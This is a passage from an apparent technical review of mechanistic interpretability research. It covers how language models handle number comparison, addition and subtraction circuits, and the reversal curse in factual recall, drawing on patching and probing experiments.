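An ordinary transformer is less constrained, because it can transform the current number's vector before comparing it with the others. In the small model, one direction carried most of the information about order. Patching it changed how long the model kept selecting a number at 40% of the relevant positions, but changed which number it reported less than 1% of the time. A larger model could in principle reverse the sign of the vector's component along such a direction when the question contains "minimum", and leave the rest of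 the vector unchanged. The two tasks would then have mirrored mechanisms, and the word "minimum" would affect the computation before the comparison produced a result.

### Yes-or-no comparisons in six models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked whether different models compare numbers in the same way. Their prompts had the form "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and all six models got at least 98% right. For each question whose answer was yes, they swapped the numbers to make a "no" prompt, then patched activations from the "yes" prompt into the "no" prompt. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "yes".

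| Model | Strongest head | Its score | Next head's score | "Yes" and "no" already separate before that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, by layer 13 |
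| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Partly, by layer 18 |

The last column comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the Qwen models, the strongest heads' outputs split along the first component into one group for "yes" prompts and one for "no" prompts, but the residual stream entering those layers did not show this split. In Llama and Gemma, the residual stream was already split before the strongest heads' layers, so Bhardia and colleagues concluded that these heads pass on and amplify an existing signal. They describe the computation in these two models as distributed across many heads.

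To test whether the first component affects the answer, they added multiples of it to a head's output. In Qwen2.5-3B, this shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" roughly in proportion to the amount added, and often flipped the answer. They also found that head 12 of layer 20 feeds that model's two strongest heads, one of which contributes most to a neuron that promotes "yes" and the other to a neuron that promotes "no".

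The difference between families is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Gemma has no dominant head, but Llama's strongest head stands out from its second-strongest more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The early split is better evidence for Llama, but a plot of two components can miss information along other directions. The Qwen models could also have compared the numbers at the second number's position, where Hindupur and colleagues found the comparison, before the strongest heads moved the result to the end of the prompt.

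Swapping the numbers does test the converse case in a logical sense, since "Is 1923 > 1987?" has the same answer as "Is 1987 < 1923?". But any working mechanism for "greater than" has to handle both orders, and Bhardia and colleagues never changed the ">" sign. Their prompts cover only half of the possible combinations:

| Question | Is the first number larger? | Answer | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
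| Is 1987 > 1923? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 1923 > 1987? | No | No | Yes |
| Is 1987 < 1923? | Yes | No | No |
| Is 1923 < 1987? | No | Yes | No |

In the tested half of the questions, the first number is larger exactly when the answer is "yes". The component that Bhardia and colleagues call a "greater than" signal might therefore be a general signal for "yes". Testing the other half would distinguish the two. "Is 1987 < 1923?" should fall in the same group as "Is 1987 > 1923?" if the signal means "greater than", and in the opposite group if it means "yes". Until someone runs that test, we cannot tell from the steering results how these models handle "less than".

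### Where the word "smaller" might act

To answer both kinds of question, a model must use the word that specifies the larger or smaller number, and word order limits where it can do so. In "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", "maximum" comes before the numbers and can affect what the model computes at their positions. In "Between 99 and 61, which is smaller?", the model reaches 61 before "smaller", so its computation at 61 can't depend on that word. If Qwen still compared the numbers there, it would have to apply "smaller" to the result afterward.

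In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, using both word orders and both comparison words. The models were generally more accurate when the comparison word came first. Having the question before the quantities may help with the comparison, or that phrasing may simply be more familiar. Accuracy fell with every wording when the quantities were close, which would be expected whether the mechanisms are shared or separate.

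To see how the models reached their answers, Sasaki and colleagues split each comparison into a difference between the numerals and a difference between the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the base-10 logarithms give

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

The negative total means that 1.2 m is longer. The models seemed to combine rough versions of the two differences instead of converting both quantities to one unit. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger alone explained 82% of the variation in the model's preference, while the exact total explained 69%. For close pairs, these rough cues explained 76% and the exact total only 2%. Patching the two differences also controlled the models' answers better than patching the sizes of the two quantities. The effect was strongest at the end of the second quantity.

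A model could read these signed differences in reverse to find the smaller quantity, just as it could with Qwen's layer 15 direction. However, the patching experiments used only "larger", and always placed it before the quantities. The behavioural tests offer an easier way to check. If "smaller" uses the same flawed differences in reverse, a model that wrongly picks 110 cm as the larger length should also pick 1.2 m as the smaller one. Separate mechanisms with similar flaws could produce the same pattern, but if the errors did not match, a fully shared comparison would be hard to defend.

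A model can also contain the result of a comparison and still fail to use it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probes could identify the larger number from the activations of seven models, yet those models correctly answered only 50% to 70% of questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Another probe could estimate the logarithm of the ratio between the numbers, which gives which number is larger and by what factor. Comparing and answering could therefore be separate steps, and a word like "smaller" could reverse the choice between them. It is unknown whether the models work this way, and every question asked for the larger number.

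Some evidence comes from a question that calls for the smaller number. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models whether one person was born before another, which is true when the first birth year is smaller. They shifted the activations for the second person along a direction that tracked birth years, and this often flipped the answers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen the effect vanished at about layer 16, just after the layers where Hindupur and colleagues located the comparison for "maximum". The match is suggestive, but Qwen got at most 58% of the birth-year questions right with any prompt, so it may not have been comparing the years reliably.

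The most direct comparison of the two words so far, *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), examines how models represent the numbers themselves. Hu and colleagues collected vectors for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences such as "A number bigger than two is three" and "A number lower than two is one", along with arithmetic and other tasks. Most tasks used largely separate parts of the vector space, but the numbers kept similar positions relative to one another, and linear maps could align most tasks well. This resembles a mirrored mechanism. However, the vectors represent the number that completes each sentence rather than the outcome of a comparison, and Hu and colleagues did not intervene on them.

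The number vectors in Qwen2.5-Math also differed between "greater" and "smaller" sentences. People find it easier to compare 1 with 2 than 8 with 9, and the vectors showed a similar effect of size only in the "greater" sentences.

An experiment on a different task suggests a way to find which attention heads in Qwen read the word "minimum". *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies a model that takes both images and text and lists letters from left to right unless the prompt specifies the opposite order. Only 16 of the model's 1,152 attention heads read that instruction. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the instruction, the model went back to left to right in 98.4% of lists. When they blocked all the other heads, it still listed the letters from right to left in 98.4%. In Qwen, heads that bring the word "minimum" to the second number's position before the layer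 14 and 15 neurons are computed could change the comparison, while heads that bring it to the end of the prompt after layer 15 could only change how the model uses the result.

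## Addition and subtraction in small transformers

Adding a number and subtracting it are inverse functions, so arithmetic is a cleaner test of whether a model reuses a mechanism in reverse than "larger" and "smaller" are. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024, revised July 2026) trained small models on both operations and traced how they work. The models use most of the same components for both, but represent addition's carry and subtraction's borrow along different directions. A circuit map that accounted for nearly all of the models' addition missed part of their subtraction. Large models also share some components between the operations, but nobody seems to have tested the best-understood addition mechanism in a large model on subtraction.

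### Adding 207 and subtracting 207

Adding 207 to 395 gives 602, and subtracting 207 from 602 gives 395 again. No other number plus 207 equals 602, so adding 207 and subtracting 207 are inverse functions. But the sum 602 alone isn't enough to recover the two numbers that were added.

The two operations also undo each other within a single column of digits. Adding 7 modulo 10 (keeping only the last digit of the result) rearranges the digits 0 to 9, and subtracting 7 modulo 10 puts them back. The harder part is passing a carry between columns in addition, or a borrow in subtraction.

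Order also matters in subtraction, since 602 − 207 is 395 but 207 − 602 is −395. Quirke and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of question: addition, subtraction with a positive answer and subtraction with a negative answer.

### The 46 models

Quirke and colleagues trained 16 models on addition only, 7 on subtraction only and 23 on both. Most have two or three layers, three or four attention heads per layer, and about 10 million parameters. Every digit is a separate token, and the numbers in a question have 5 to 15 digits, depending on the model. There are 10 billion possible additions of two five-digit numbers, and each training step used new questions, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

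Early versions failed when a carry or borrow had to pass through several columns, which rarely happens with random numbers. The researchers made such cases more common in the training data. They count a model as accurate if it gets fewer than 10 questions in a million wrong on each operation it learned. Twenty-nine models meet this standard: 13 of the addition models, 14 of the mixed ones and 2 of the 7 trained on subtraction alone. The other five subtraction models got between 487 and 6,672 questions per million wrong.

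### One sum and one difference

People usually add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. The models write the leftmost digit first, and in 395 + 207 that digit depends on the carry from the units. By studying the trained models, Quirke and colleagues arrived at an algorithm that produces the leftmost digit first.

The algorithm gives each column a carry state. The state is 0 if the two digits add up to 8 or less, because the column can't produce a carry, and 1 if they add up to 10 or more, because it always does. If they add up to exactly 9, the state is U, for uncertain, because the column produces a carry only if it receives one. A rule then combines a column's own state X with the state Y of the columns to its right:

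combined state = Y if X is U, and X otherwise.

The units column receives nothing, so it is never uncertain.

| 395 + 207 | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits add up to | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Carry state | 0 | U | 1 |
| Combined state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry received | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 6 | 0 | 2 |

For subtraction, the algorithm compares the digits instead. A column's borrow state is 0 if the upper digit is larger, 1 if it is smaller and U if the two are equal. These states combine by the same rule as in addition.

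| 602 − 207 | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits compared | 6 > 2 | 0 = 0 | 2 < 7 |
| Borrow state | 0 | U | 1 |
| Combined state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Borrow taken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer digit | 3 | 9 | 5 |

Replacing each digit of the first number with 9 minus that digit turns the borrow test into the carry test. For example, 602 becomes 397, and a column of 602 − 207 has borrow state 1 exactly when the same column of 397 + 207 has carry state 1. The U's match as well. The two tests therefore correspond mathematically, but a model could still learn them separately.

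In 207 − 602, the leftmost column needs a borrow but has no column to borrow from, so the answer is negative. The algorithm then computes 602 − 207 and puts a minus sign in front. Because the models write the sign first, they may have to resolve a whole chain of borrows before they can write anything. Mixed models also lean towards a positive answer if the first digit of the question is 8 or 9, a shortcut that is sometimes wrong.

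### Finding the algorithm in the models

To look for this algorithm, Quirke and colleagues divided each model into nodes, each consisting of one attention head or one MLP layer at one token position. For each step of the algorithm, they used an automated search to find candidate nodes that attended to the right digits and came early enough for later steps to use their output. They then ablated each candidate to see whether the expected errors appeared.

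The search found every required step in all 27 accurate addition and mixed models, though different models used different heads for the same step. When the researchers patched activations in four models to change only the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on it changed. The algorithm resolves every U by the equals sign, but the models seem to do so two or three tokens later, when an answer digit requires the result.

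### How much subtraction reuses from addition

Nine of the 23 mixed models learned both operations from scratch. For the other 14, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate addition model into part of a new model, then trained it on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one of these 14 models, they counted the nodes that each type of question used. The model used 96 nodes in all, 48 of them from the addition model.

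| Questions | Of the 48 inserted nodes | Of the other 48 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 (88%) | 19 (40%) |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 (83%) | 30 (63%) |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 (60%) | 24 (50%) |

At least 34 of the 48 inserted nodes must serve both addition and positive-answer subtraction, because the counts for the two operations, 42 and 40, add up to 34 more than 48. The model mostly adapted its addition circuit to subtraction instead of building a new one. Nodes in the mixed models trained from scratch also serve both operations, so the reuse doesn't depend on starting with addition weights.

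However, the addition weights had to change for the models to subtract accurately. In some models, Quirke and colleagues restored the inserted weights to their original values every 100 training steps. A six-digit model in which they restored both heads and MLPs got 17 per million additions wrong and 3,120 per million subtractions wrong. The six-digit models whose inserted weights could change freely got at most 5 per million subtractions wrong.

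Unlike the imaginary difference model, which used one subtraction for two questions, a node shared by addition and subtraction has to compute a separate result for each. A node that originally added two digits typically came to calculate three things at once. For 7 and 3, these are the last digit of 7 + 3, which is 0, and the differences 7 − 3 and 3 − 7, which are 4 and 6 if 9 follows 0 when counting down. Each difference determines the other, because they always add up to 0 or 10, but neither determines the last digit of the sum. For example, 8 and 4 have the same differences as 7 and 3, but their sum ends in 2.

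Some of the overlap may also reflect the models' small size. A model with three layers and four heads per layer has only 15 nodes at each token position, and it must read the same pairs of digits for all three types of question. Li and Subramani showed that even unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, can share heads and MLP layers.

### What the two operations do not share

Quirke and colleagues also compared the directions along which one mixed model reads the final carry or borrow. They measured the absolute cosine of the angle between each pair of directions, where 1 means the directions lie along the same line and 0 means they are at right angles.

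The borrow directions for positive and negative answers were similar, with a cosine of about 0.9. The carry direction for addition was nearly perpendicular to them, with a cosine of about 0.21, so a probe trained to read the carry would pick up little of the borrow. Carry and borrow could still use mirrored mechanisms, since a fixed rotation could link their directions.

The model also has no simple switch between operations. Quirke and colleagues took the whole state that feeds the final step in an addition question and patched it into a subtraction question. The model then wrote the correct addition digit 96% of the time, so the final step works for both operations. No change along a single direction had this effect. The choice of operation is spread over many dimensions, unlike in the imaginary twin model, where changing one sign turns one computation into the other. Both findings come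 from one model, trained once, so they may not hold for the others.

### The missing part of the subtraction circuit

A good circuit map should contain every node the model needs for the task. To test their map, Quirke and colleagues replaced the output of every node outside it with that node's average output. They measured how much of the model's original accuracy remained, which is a simple test of faithfulness.

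For a five-digit addition model, the map contained 48 of 152 nodes and preserved 94% of the accuracy. When they replaced the other nodes' outputs with outputs from random questions, a harsher test, 62% remained. Random sets of 48 nodes preserved nothing in either test. In the mixed models, the map worked well for addition but much less well for subtraction:

| Share of accuracy that remained | 6-digit mixed model | 8-digit mixed model |
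|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | about 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | about 0.37 | 0.66 |

The reduced models still chose the right operation and wrote the correct sign, but they got particular answer digits wrong. The researchers traced these errors to attention heads in the last layer that signal whether to borrow. The map included these heads at some positions but not where the digits went wrong. In the six-digit model, restoring about ten of the missing nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94% of its original accuracy. Adding random nodes instead made little difference until there were about 80.

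The map had left out the heads because Quirke and colleagues built it by removing nodes one at a time. Suppose three heads each add 1 to a borrow signal, and the next MLP layer subtracts 1 from the answer digit whenever the signal is above 0.5. Removing any one head leaves a signal of 2, so the answer stays the same and each head looks unnecessary. If the map leaves out all three, the sufficiency test removes them together, so the signal falls to 0 and the digit is wrong. The real MLP layers respond to the carry or borrow in roughly this all-or-nothing way.

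In the six-digit model, three attention heads jointly represent the borrow. Patching all three together to reverse the borrow changed the answer digit every time, while patching any one alone had almost no effect. A control patch that left the borrow unchanged never changed the digit.

The eight-digit model relies mainly on one head instead of three, so this explanation fits it less well. When the researchers removed that head, another route may have partly compensated for its loss, since they found the signal sometimes arrives through the residual stream instead of last-layer attention. They also have not located where the model resolves the borrow before these heads deliver it.

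The map came from the same procedure for both operations, and an auditor who tested it only on addition would have accepted it.

### Shared heads in large models

Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models work like their small ones. Earlier work on a large model, LLaMA2-7B, found that almost the same attention heads are important for addition and subtraction, though the sizes of their effects differ. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) looked for heads that mattered to sums such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" but not to altered prompts such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Fewer than 5% of the model's heads had a notable effect.

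These heads mostly fetch information. Some attend to the two numbers and others to the word or symbol for the operation, and later MLP layers compute the answer. Multiplication and division also use many of these heads, so the overlap between addition and subtraction is weak evidence of a special link between inverse operations.

The shared heads also aren't equally important to each operation. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports the effect of disabling each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn. Disabling one head lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Disabling another lowered addition accuracy only to 92.5%, but lowered average accuracy across the four basic operations by 12 points.

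### The neurons that calculate

If the heads mainly supply the numbers, comparing the MLP neurons should reveal more about the calculation itself. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) ranked the neurons in Llama 3 8B by how well their activity distinguished different calculations in the units, tens or hundreds column. Among the top 100 neurons in a layer, the average overlap between addition and subtraction was 19% for units, 9.2% for tens and 19.8% for hundreds. They concluded that the two operations use mostly different neurons.

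The overlap is still far more than chance would produce. A layer has about 14,000 of these neurons, so two random sets of 100 would share less than one on average. Baeumel and colleagues also used only problems without carries or borrows, so the comparison leaves out the part of the calculation that the small models represent differently. They patched neurons between two additions or between two subtractions, but not from one operation to the other.

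*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed account of addition in a large model, found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that the model uses both for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the internal result of such a question into an ordinary sum, the model usually produced the number, such as 14, and never a month.

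| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only these neurons in layer 18's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same work, explains how these neurons add. The model represents each number as a set of positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions, 14 is at position 4, and on a circle with two positions it is at 0. Groups of neurons compute the sum's position on each circle separately, and together these positions identify the answer.

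Neither the paper nor Goodfire's account tests subtraction. Feucht and colleagues list questions such as "what month is 4 months before July?" as outside the scope of their study. The model may use the addition neurons for subtraction too, or it may use different neurons.

The circles do suggest how the same neurons could subtract. Adding k turns a number's position by some angle b, and subtracting k turns it back by the same angle. If a is the angle of the starting number, then

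cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b
cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b.

The formulas for cos(a + b) and cos(a − b) differ only in the sign of sin b, as do those for sin(a + b) and sin(a − b). An earlier layer could therefore flip the sign of sin b, and the addition neurons could then compute a − b. On the circle with ten positions, for instance, this turns subtracting 4 into adding 6. On the circle with two positions, adding and subtracting give the same result, so the neurons that track odd and even numbers could serve both operations unchanged.

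One way to check would be to disable the 28 neurons and ask the model questions such as "What month is four months before July?" If accuracy fell as sharply as it does for "after" questions, the model probably uses the neurons for both kinds of question. Patching the model's internal result for the July question into an ordinary sum would show whether it had computed 3, the number for March.

### The answer and its sign

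Late in the computation, addition and subtraction look much more alike. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (*Beyond the Readout*, 2026) searched Gemma4-12B for a small set of directions that controls the answer just before the model writes it. They found one set for addition and another for subtraction, then tried each on the other operation. When the problems were in the same format (text or images), the set from the other operation had on average 77.3% of the effect of the operation's own set, after subtracting the effect of random directions. A fitted rotation and change of scale raised this to 82.8%.

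This result concerns how the model represents the answer, not how it calculates it. Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 equal 52, so the model has to write the same digits for both. Juan and colleagues found the same arrangement of numbers in some of these directions when they asked the model only to repeat a number.

A model that represents its answers the same way for addition and subtraction can still fail to write them correctly for one of the two. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models that had not yet been trained to follow requests (instruction tuning). Qwen3-8B got almost every addition right but only about 57% of subtractions. Nearly all its errors came when the answer should have been negative, and the other models showed a similar pattern. They often produced the right number without the minus sign. OLMo-2-13B, for example, got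 3.7% of the negative answers right, or 95.6% if missing minus signs are ignored.

Probes on the last layer of three of the models predicted with at least 99% accuracy whether the answer should be negative, so that layer contained the information, but it didn't reach the output. The models made the same errors when a − b was rewritten as −b + a, which suggests that the problem was writing negative answers, not subtraction itself. Instruction-tuned versions of the eight models got 88% to 100% of the negative answers right.

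## Facts trained in one direction: the reversal curse

A model can compute which of two numbers is larger, but it has to learn the name of Tom Cruise's mother from text and store it in its weights. When the text gives such a fact in only one direction, the model often can't recall it in the other. This failure, called the reversal curse, is strong evidence that models can store a relation and its converse separately. Researchers disagree about the cause. In 2026 one group got an ordinary language model to overcome the curse about half the time, without training it on any of the reversed facts.

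### Invented directors and real mothers

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on facts about invented people, including that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The name came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in new wordings.

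| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

A model might form a reverse association that is too weak to change its answer. To check, Berglund and colleagues compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. None of the 12 runs across four model sizes showed a significant difference.

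The training data also included facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such sentences are reversible, but this didn't help. Using more data, other training settings or a different model, Llama-7b, didn't help either. In a related experiment, models were trained on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question. They followed these instructions more than 80% of the time when the question came before the answer, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first.

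The same paper tested GPT-4 on 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked it to name a child of each parent, it gave the celebrity's name for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. Llama-1 models without any chat training showed the same gap, which suggests that the gap isn't only due to chat training that discourages GPT-4 from discussing private individuals.

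The celebrity result is weaker evidence than the result for invented facts, because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4's training text contained. Also, the two questions are not equally specific, since a parent may have several children.

### In the weights, in the prompt or in both directions

The curse affects facts that a model has learned in training, but models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues showed GPT-3 models three worked examples, then gave them each fact in one order and asked for it in the other. Every model scored 100% in both directions except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of them. In such prompts, both the name and the description come before the answer, so attention heads can retrieve either one.

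A model may also have read the fact in both directions, in which case it doesn't need to reverse anything. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that ordinary text gives common facts both ways. For example, some sentences say that Paris is the capital of France, and others say that the capital of France is Paris. Rare facts may appear only once, and so in only one direction.

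| Where the model got the fact | Can it answer the reverse question? |
|---|---|
| Training text, in one direction | Almost never, in the experiments with invented people |
| The prompt | Almost always |
| Training text, in both directions | Often, but this requires no reversal |

A correct answer about a famous person is therefore poor evidence that a model can reverse a fact it has learned. Researchers use invented people because they can control which direction of each fact appears in the training data.

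*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the names in a statement doesn't always produce a valid one, because the relation may have to change to its converse as well. The usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", is therefore slightly misleading. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse as difficulty with b R⁻¹ a in a model that handles a R b well, where R⁻¹ is the converse of R.

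### A separate weight for each direction

The simplest explanation is that the two directions depend on different weights, and training changes only one of them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved this for a model that reads one token and predicts the next. In its simplest version, the model has one weight Θ for each ordered pair of tokens:

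p(y after x) = exp(Θ_xy) / Σ_v exp(Θ_xv),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Tom" and "Mary", and all four weights start at zero. The model sees "Tom" followed by "Mary", and its loss is −log p(Mary after Tom). The slope of this loss is

- p(Mary after Tom) − 1 = −0.5 for the weight from Tom to Mary
- p(Tom after Tom) = 0.5 for the weight from Tom to Tom
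- 0 for both weights from Mary, because the loss doesn't depend on them.

Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope. With a step size of 1, the first two steps give:

| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from Tom to Mary | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Weight from Tom to Tom | 0 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Weight from Mary to Tom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight from Mary to Mary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
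| Probability of Mary after Tom | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Probability of Tom after Mary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More training would bring the probability of "Mary" after "Tom" close to 1, but the probability of "Tom" after "Mary" would stay at 0.50. Training on other pairs in both directions wouldn't help either, because it would change other weights.

If the weights form a matrix with a row for each token the model reads, Mary now has the largest weight in the Tom row. Tom also has the largest weight in the Mary column, so the matrix contains the information for the reverse question. But the model can only read along rows, so it would have to use the transpose to answer that question from the same weights.

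Real models represent tokens as vectors that can overlap. If x and y are the vectors for the first and second token, the score for y after x becomes xᵀΘy. One training step of size η on "x then y" changes the reverse score by

η (x · y) (y · x − Σ_v p(v after x) v · x).

The change is zero if x and y are at right angles, and random vectors in a space with many dimensions nearly are. For such vectors, Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

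reverse loss now / reverse loss at start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at start)^ε,

where ε can be as small as desired if the vectors have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, training could cut the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of what it was.

They also proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that reads an entity and a relation and predicts the other entity. Training raises the probability of the right answer towards 1 in the direction it covers, but in the other direction the probability never rises above that of a random guess. Under the proof's strong assumptions, however, the relation token has no effect on the prediction, so the model can't represent "parent" and "child" as different relations, let alone as converses.

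Zhu and colleagues trained a deeper model, a 24-layer transformer, on 140 pairs in both directions and another 60 in one direction. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the directions missing from its training. The researchers also measured how strongly each entity alone predicted its partner. The scores were high in every direction the model had seen and close to zero in the others.

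### Storage or retrieval?

Another explanation is that a model learns the connection but can't retrieve it when asked in the reverse direction. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented people. They tested the models with open questions, scored by how many words of the right answer appeared, and with four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of scores across the six models.

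| Order in training | Question | Open answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Who fits this description? | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Name, then description | What is this person known for? | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Description, then name | Who fits this description? | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description, then name | What is this person known for? | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

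In the first row, the curse disappears when the models are given the possible answers. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models understand the connection between name and description, and that the problem is more likely in recalling it backward.

The models in the third row could usually produce the name from the description, yet did about as well as guessing when they had to choose the name from a list. Lin and colleagues suggest that models tend to recall facts by starting from a name, which doesn't work if the training text put the description first. Listing names as options would then lead the model to start from the name anyway.

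Two further tests support this. When the researchers asked the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, between 70.5% and 100% of those facts began with a name, depending on the model and the question. By one measure of how much each part of the prompt influenced the answer, names also had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 made no difference to this preference, and practice questions about some people didn't help with questions about others.

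But a model could answer the multiple-choice questions correctly even if it had stored the facts in only one direction. Suppose it has learned only to go from Daphne Barrington to *A Journey Through Time*. When asked who directed the film, it can recall the description that goes with each of the four names listed and choose the one that matches, which requires only forward recall. The preference for starting from names suggests that the models do something like this, and they could do it even with separate weights for the two directions.

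### Reverse recall in frontier models

Recent frontier models still do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but the gap is much smaller than in the early experiments. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, though newer ones have since appeared. A direct question asked for the item that came second in the Wikipedia text, and a reverse question asked for the item that came first. For example, if the text said that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question asked which band played its first gig there.

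Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" to mean written reasoning or other extra computation before the answer. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking added about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse questions, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions without thinking.

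These figures can't be compared directly with the near-zero scores for invented people, because frontier models are trained on so much text that it may state many of the test facts in both directions. For example, Wikipedia may put Oasis first, while a concert guide or a history of the club puts the club first. The remaining gap probably reflects a mixture of facts that appeared in only one direction and facts that appeared much more often in one direction than in the other.

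In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the forward one, and for nine of the models it was easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. But the models could also have it only in the forward direction, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can again recall the fact forward. Their test of whether a model has stored a fact also goes forward, since it gives the model the original text up to the second item and asks it to continue.

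Thinking could help in the same way. A model might list some bands that played in Manchester, then check where each one played first. Calderon and colleagues favour a more general explanation, that thinking helps models find facts they have already stored. Models built for thinking used it to recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but a much smaller share of the facts they hadn't stored. Either way, the final answer doesn't show whether the model had a separate entry for the reverse direction.

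### Two representations of one person

Mary is the model's output in "Tom's parent is Mary" and part of its input in "Mary's child is Tom". Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that models don't connect these two roles. The lower layers form one representation of Mary when the model reads her name, and the upper layers form another when it is about to write it. If the two aren't consistent, what the model learns about Mary in one role doesn't carry over to the other.

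To test this, Wang and Sun first removed the names and gave every person and relation a single trainable vector. They then trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the second person in each fact. The facts used six pairs of converse relations, all of them inverse functions. The training data included every fact in both directions for one group of people and in only one direction for another group.

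The models learned to supply the missing directions. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 without any change to the training objective or reversed copies of the test facts.

They then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, so that the models had to read and write names as language models do. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%, regardless of model depth.

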